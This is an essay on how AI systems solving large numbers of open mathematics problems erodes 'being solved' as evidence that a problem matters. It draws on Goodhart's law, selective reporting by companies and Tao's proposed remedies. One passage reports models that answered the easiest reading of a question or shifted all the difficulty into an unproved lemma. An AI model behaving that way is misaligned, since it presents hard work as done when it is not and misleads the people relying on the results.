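In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston argued that mathematicians advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of this. He compared the mistake of counting theorems to printing out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then realising that one didn't want the list. People who do this usually discover that they wanted to understand something about primes.

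Early in his career, Thurston quickly proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, people began to leave the field. Mathematicians advised each other not to go into it because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped studying foliations.

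He believed that many interesting and approachable questions remained. He thought people left partly because his papers assumed so much background that newcomers found them hard to learn from. People also wanted to understand things for themselves and needed credit for theorems, and he thought he had left them too little opportunity for either.

He took a different approach to his next subject, three-dimensional spaces. He conjectured that all such spaces have a certain geometric structure, and proved this for a large class of them. He then concentrated on explaining his way of thinking, and sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. He deliberately didn't rush to publish every proof he had, which left room for others to find their own, and the field thrived.

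One unusually productive person could therefore drive others out of a field by solving its problems. OpenAI's October release may have had a similar effect on several fields at once. In The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science, said that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes" and that young researchers had had little time to adapt. The foliations case is a single example, described by the person at its centre, so it can't show how often researchers leave a field for this reason.

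Thurston also had a personal reason to write the essay. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had warned against speculative mathematics and used his work on three-dimensional spaces as an example, complaining that he had never fully published the proof. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget this. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn agreed that he had identified weaknesses in how mathematicians teach and communicate. But they thought a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience to what others need.

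They had a point, since most people need complete and reliable proofs more than Thurston did. He acknowledged that people sometimes want an accepted result only so they can rely on it, as number theorists did with the Riemann hypothesis. Lean can now give them that certainty within a day, but a certified answer doesn't teach anyone a new way of thinking or give students a reason to enter the field.

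### Announcing, searching and training

People can optimise for solved problems when they choose what to announce, when they choose what to try, and when they train the model.

There is plenty of evidence of selective announcements. OpenAI publicised ten solutions in August without listing its failures, and in October it published only the results it judged significant enough. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Tao described AI's record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The same article gives a full count for AlphaEvolve, which improved on the best known result for 23 of its 67 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on eight. Reporting only the 23 improvements would have been accurate, but it would have made the system look much better.

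AI companies have searched whole lists of problems. Google DeepMind tried every open problem on Bloom's site, and OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models are very good at looking through big lists for easy problems, which people find tedious and thankless. When trying a problem is this easy, nobody has to decide first that it deserves the effort, and most of the early signal came from that decision.

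The evidence about training is indirect. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a statement by mathematicians and other scholars, explains that developers can generate huge numbers of problems and have a computer check the proofs, which gives them almost unlimited feedback for training. Developers often assume that this will also improve the model's reasoning about other subjects.

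Some of the models' habits are what one would expect from such training. Aletheia tended to answer the easiest reading of a question, and AlphaProof Nexus kept moving the entire difficulty into one unproved lemma. But the published results can't show that training caused these habits. Whatever training the models had, it didn't limit them to trivial results, as the unit distance disproof shows.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

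A measure can fail for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

**Regressional.** A proxy usually equals the true goal plus some error, so anyone who picks the highest scores also tends to pick large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Suppose the quality of results and the error in judging them are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. A result that looks 10 points better than average is then, on average, only 5 points better.

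Selective announcements make solved problems a weaker signal. Someone who tries hundreds of problems and announces the most surprising success selects partly for real achievement and partly for mistakes that make a result look surprising, such as overlooking a relevant paper from 1977. According to *Embedded Agency*, this form of Goodhart's law seems the easiest to correct, because one can discount impressive results by the expected error.

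In **extremal** Goodhart, the relationship between the proxy and the goal breaks down outside the conditions in which people observed it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind speed, which rises with height differently near the ground than it does higher up. People learned that solved problems tended to matter at a time when a few experts chose which ones to work on. A system that tries 700 problems in a week is far outside those conditions. Nobody has had time to observe the new relationship, so there is no standard way to discount a solution as evidence of importance.

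**Causal.** A teacher who alters pupils' marks raises the marks without the learning that used to cause them to rise. Mathematicians used to solve a problem because it interested them, and it often interested them because it mattered. An AI system run across many problems can solve one that interests nobody. When a literature search moves a problem from open to solved, the count of solved problems rises without any new mathematics.

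In the **adversarial** case, someone with different goals may know which measure others rely on and try to do well on it. This need not be dishonest. AI companies want customers and investors, who are more likely to have heard of a Millennium Prize Problem than of sofic groups. The companies therefore have a reason to spend millions of dollars on the prize problem even if specialists would learn more from something else.

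Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" here. In the story, which they treat as possibly untrue, British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The mathematical equivalent would be inventing conjectures in order to solve them. AI already helps formulate problems, but there is no evidence that anyone has used it this way to raise a count of solved problems. The Leiden Declaration warns of a less deliberate version, in which researchers choose questions because AI can handle them and not because experts consider them significant.

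These forms often occur together. If a company tries every problem on a list and then publicises only its solutions to the famous ones, all four may apply. Publishing the number of attempts helps readers correct for lucky successes and selective reporting, but it can't make anyone interested in an obscure problem.

In mild cases a high score is still a good sign, though not as good as it looks. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, a higher score can go with a worse result among the top scores. Similarly, being solved can become evidence that a problem is unimportant.

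### An invented list of 1,000 problems

The table uses invented numbers for a list of 100 important problems and 900 obscure ones. The important problems are harder, but people prefer to work on them. The table shows what happens when people work on the list, and when three AI systems each try every problem on it.

| Solver | Important problems solved | Obscure problems solved | Share of solved problems that are important | Likelihood ratio |
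|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 50% | 9 |
| Weak AI | 1 of 100 | 72 of 900 | 1.4% | 0.125 |
| Stronger AI | 30 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 5.3% | 0.5 |
| Perfect AI | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 10% | 1 |

The likelihood ratio is the solver's success rate on important problems divided by its success rate on obscure ones. People solve 9% of the important problems and 1% of the obscure ones, so their ratio is 9. Before anyone solves a problem, the odds that it is important are 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives 1 to 1, so half of the problems people solve are important.

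The weak AI solves 1% of the important problems and 8% of the obscure ones, so it is one eighth as likely to solve an important problem as an obscure one. If all we know about a problem is that the weak AI solved it, we should think it less likely to be important than we did before.

The stronger AI solves 30 important problems, more than three times as many as people do, so it is more useful to anyone who wants answers. But a solution from it is still evidence against a problem's importance, because it also solves 540 obscure problems. A system's output can become much more valuable while its solving a problem becomes a much weaker sign that the problem is important.

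Failure becomes the useful signal instead, because the problems an AI fails to solve are more likely to be important. The stronger AI leaves 70 important problems and 360 obscure ones unsolved, so about 16% of the remaining problems are important, compared with 10% at the start. Bloom was choosing from a similar set of unsolved problems in August 2026.

We can't learn which problems matter from the perfect AI's success, because it would solve each problem whether or not it mattered. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, discusses a similar machine that Yehuda Rav imagined in 1999, which could decide any properly stated mathematical question. Logicians have proved that no such machine can exist, but Rav used the idea to argue that a proof is worth more than a true-or-false answer, because it also contains methods and connections that mathematicians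 can use elsewhere. AI systems supply proofs as well as answers, so they are more useful than Rav's machine. But with a perfect AI, the only sign that a problem mattered would be that somebody had bothered to ask about it or read the solution.

Choosing what to announce can also restore the signal. If the owners of the stronger AI asked specialists which results to publicise, and the specialists picked the 30 important ones and 30 others, half of the announced results would again be important. But the signal would then come from the specialists' choice, not from the fact that AI had solved the problems.

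### How the example compares with the real list

Real data are too incomplete to give a reliable ratio, but they allow a rough check. Bloom considered about one in ten of the open problems especially interesting and difficult, and he estimated that AI had solved three to five problems of that calibre. The number of solved problems on his site had risen by 145 since October 2025. If AI was responsible for half of that increase, between 4% and 7% of the problems it solved were of that calibre. This is below the one in ten on the open list, as in the example, but people may reasonably disagree with both Bloom's estimate and the assumption that AI was responsible for half.

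The example also assumes that important problems are harder for AI. In some fields they could be easier, because people have written more about them and developed more tools for them. The October release is weak evidence of this. Its ratio was a little over 2 if the problems in the AI-made "top 500" count as the important ones, though OpenAI's choice of what to publish may have raised it.

By 29 October, people and AI had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 chosen conjectures. To calculate a ratio from this, we would need to know how many of the nearly 600 other problems the same effort would have solved.

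### Whether famous problems are an exception

One could object that this applies only to obscure problems. Mathematicians knew the Riemann hypothesis mattered without seeing a solution, and they made it a goal long before any company could have picked it for being easy.

This is a good objection if the question is whether the problem was important, but it relies on what people already knew about the problem. If we were already 99% sure that a problem mattered, a solution can hardly make us surer, whoever finds it. In these cases we don't need the signal from the solution, but that doesn't mean the signal has survived.

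People also used to infer from the solution of a famous problem that the solver had found new ideas that would help with other problems. That inference has become weaker, so each solution now has to be assessed separately. The unit distance disproof led to further results, for example, but the Jacobian counterexample explains little beyond the answer.

The supply of famous problems is also limited. In September 2026, the day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao warned that people were mining good, fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). OpenAI's result had started with a rumour about other people's work. Tao said that even a rumour can now set off a massive AI effort to solve a problem before the original project has reached its full potential. He thought mathematicians might start to keep promising ideas secret,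 which would reverse centuries of open science.

Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* reports that a young mathematician named Stadlmann published a proof about the gaps between prime numbers, and that several AI companies announced numerically stronger results within days. Tao was relieved that she had published before AI "contaminated" the problem. Kiến Thức's *Nhà toán học hàng đầu phải giấu ý tưởng*, a Vietnamese news report, says that some mathematicians now share less of their unfinished work.

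In October, Tao also said that there are infinitely many mathematical problems, with no limit on their difficulty, and that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved. Good problems could still be used up, because mathematicians learn which questions are worth asking by trying them, failing, proving special cases and noticing links to other subjects. AI can produce a new conjecture in seconds, but the Riemann hypothesis gained its place in mathematics through over 150 years of such work. If AI settles most new questions within a month, few of them will acquire that kind of history.

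The answers may be worth having even if fewer problems become famous as a result. Someone waiting for a better algorithm gains nothing from a long search for it, even a fruitful one. Tao's warning applies most strongly to questions in pure mathematics whose answers almost nobody needs.

### Tao's five stages

In his essay, Tao's main remedy is to expand the goal of solving problems, adding a requirement for each thing that would otherwise go wrong. If mathematicians only tried to solve as many problems as possible, they would get many wrong proofs, like the supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that have long filled their inboxes. So somebody must also verify each solution. But a verified proof can be impossible to understand, so somebody must also explain it clearly.

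Even a clear explanation can be too polished. When people write proofs, an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a much-rewritten paragraph often shows where they struggled and where a reader should slow down. AI can make every step look equally easy. Tao recalls that when he was young, the mathematician Jean Bourgain's papers greatly frustrated him. Struggling through them taught him how Bourgain thought, and he later sought them out.

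In the fourth stage, other mathematicians digest the result and use it in their own work. In the fifth, they make it part of the standard theory and put it in textbooks, often with a better proof. Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable stage. This stage also made AI's success possible, since the models learned from theories mathematicians had organised this way.

Erdős 1196 and the unit distance disproof reached the fourth stage within weeks. The Riemann hypothesis passed the second stage in a day, but people were still working on the third ten days later. Most of the October results had not clearly passed the second stage, since only 300 of the 719 main results (about 42%) had a Lean proof, according to The Indian Express.

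The later stages are harder to fake because they depend on other people's decisions. A company can train a model to produce proofs that Lean accepts, but geometers still decide whether to build on them. These stages are therefore much better evidence of importance, though they come too late to help anyone judge an announcement. They could also become targets, for example if companies paid people to write textbook chapters about AI results.

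They also take people's time. Tao wrote in a post that nearly twenty claimed solutions to Erdős problems were waiting for assessment after the publicity about Erdős 1196 and the release of GPT-5.5, up from one or two at most. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express that nobody should release a flood of unchecked proofs and expect researchers to verify them without pay. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining and refereeing. If universities don't change what they reward, his five stages will mostly create more unpaid work.

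### Talks, analysis and disclosure

Tao also proposes that a paper should be published only if its authors can show that they are able to give a clear, accurate, expert-level talk about the result, with proper credit to earlier work. He would regard a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

This rule would have stopped Liam Price from publishing the proof of Erdős 1196 alone, because he can't check the models' work himself. He published it with seven co-authors, including Tao and Lichtman, who could give the talk. The rule seems too strict for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in parts of his proof, but number theorists could rely on the theorem once the Lean community had certified it. It would make sense to announce such a result at once and apply Tao's test to the paper that explains it.

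The test would also do little to filter out unimportant results, since anyone who can follow the short proof of the easy version of Erdős 124 could give an excellent talk about it. The test shows whether a person understands a proof, and *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) recommends similar tests for that purpose. It proposes that universities judge mathematicians by talks, discussions and oral examinations as well as papers, because papers alone no longer show what a person can do.

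People who pose problems could also mark some of them "analysis-required", so that a proof would count as a solution only if it came with an explanation of its main idea, why earlier attempts failed and what else the method can do. For the unit distance conjecture, this would have meant explaining why fixed number systems always reproduce Erdős's bound and why systems of growing degree don't. The label would discourage people from submitting proofs they don't understand. But a model can also write a plausible analysis, so someone would still have to judge it.

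The Leiden Declaration, published in June 2026, concentrates on openness. It grew out of a 2025 conference in the Netherlands and was endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, the main international body for mathematicians. Among other things, it recommends that researchers describe the tools and computing power they used in a section of every paper, actively search for earlier sources to credit, and publish in peer-reviewed journals as well as press releases. It also advises governments to consult experts and not to rely on companies' announcements.

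These rules would have prevented some of the confusion in the earlier cases, especially over credit. But the declaration has no explicit rule about reporting failed attempts. A company could fully describe the computing behind one successful proof without mentioning the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Readers can't tell whether an announced solution resembles those of the people in the invented example or those of the weak AI unless they know which problems the solver tried, how it chose them and which it failed to solve.

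The declaration is also voluntary. Its working group acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognised role in companies' decisions. Four months after the declaration came out, OpenAI released its 722 papers without naming the model or the problems it had failed to solve.

### Who judges importance once models outrun experts

Many of these remedies rely on experts to judge the work, and experts may not keep their advantage over AI. According to The Decoder, Gowers says that GPT 5.6 Pro twice solved a problem on its first attempt after he had spent considerable time on it. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Jacob Tsimerman says he expects AI to become "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do.

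Proving theorems and judging which ones matter are different skills, though a model that proves theorems better than any person might also be a better judge of their importance. It is much harder to train a model for the second skill. In the introduction to his podcast interview *Terence Tao*, Dwarkesh Patel points out that Copernicus's model of the solar system at first made less accurate predictions than the ancient model it later replaced. It took a very long time to establish that Copernicus had the better idea. Until then, his theory survived through a kind of judgement that nobody can fully describe, let alone turn into a training score.

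Part of the question could be tested by having models forecast which of the October results other mathematicians would use within five years, and later comparing their forecasts with those of specialists. If the models were more accurate, it would be reasonable to trust their judgments of usefulness. But the test would be harder to interpret if most of the later papers also came from AI, because models could cite each other's theorems thousands of times without anyone learning anything.

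If Thurston was right that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding, then people remain the authorities on whether a proof has helped them understand something, however much better models are at finding proofs. Most of the mathematicians who spoke to Understanding AI didn't expect even superhuman systems to "solve" mathematics, since solving open problems is only one reason mathematicians do it.

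Experts also still have to choose which proofs to read. According to Kiến Thức, Tao said that AI had solved about a dozen problems in his area and that he hadn't had time to read all the proofs. If he spends a month on one, he can't spend that month on the others, so his choice is some evidence that the proof is worth reading. Mathematicians used to reveal what they considered important in much the same way, by choosing which problems to work on. But reading choices are easier to distort, because publicity can affect what experts read first, and they may increasingly rely on AI to tell them which proofs to read.
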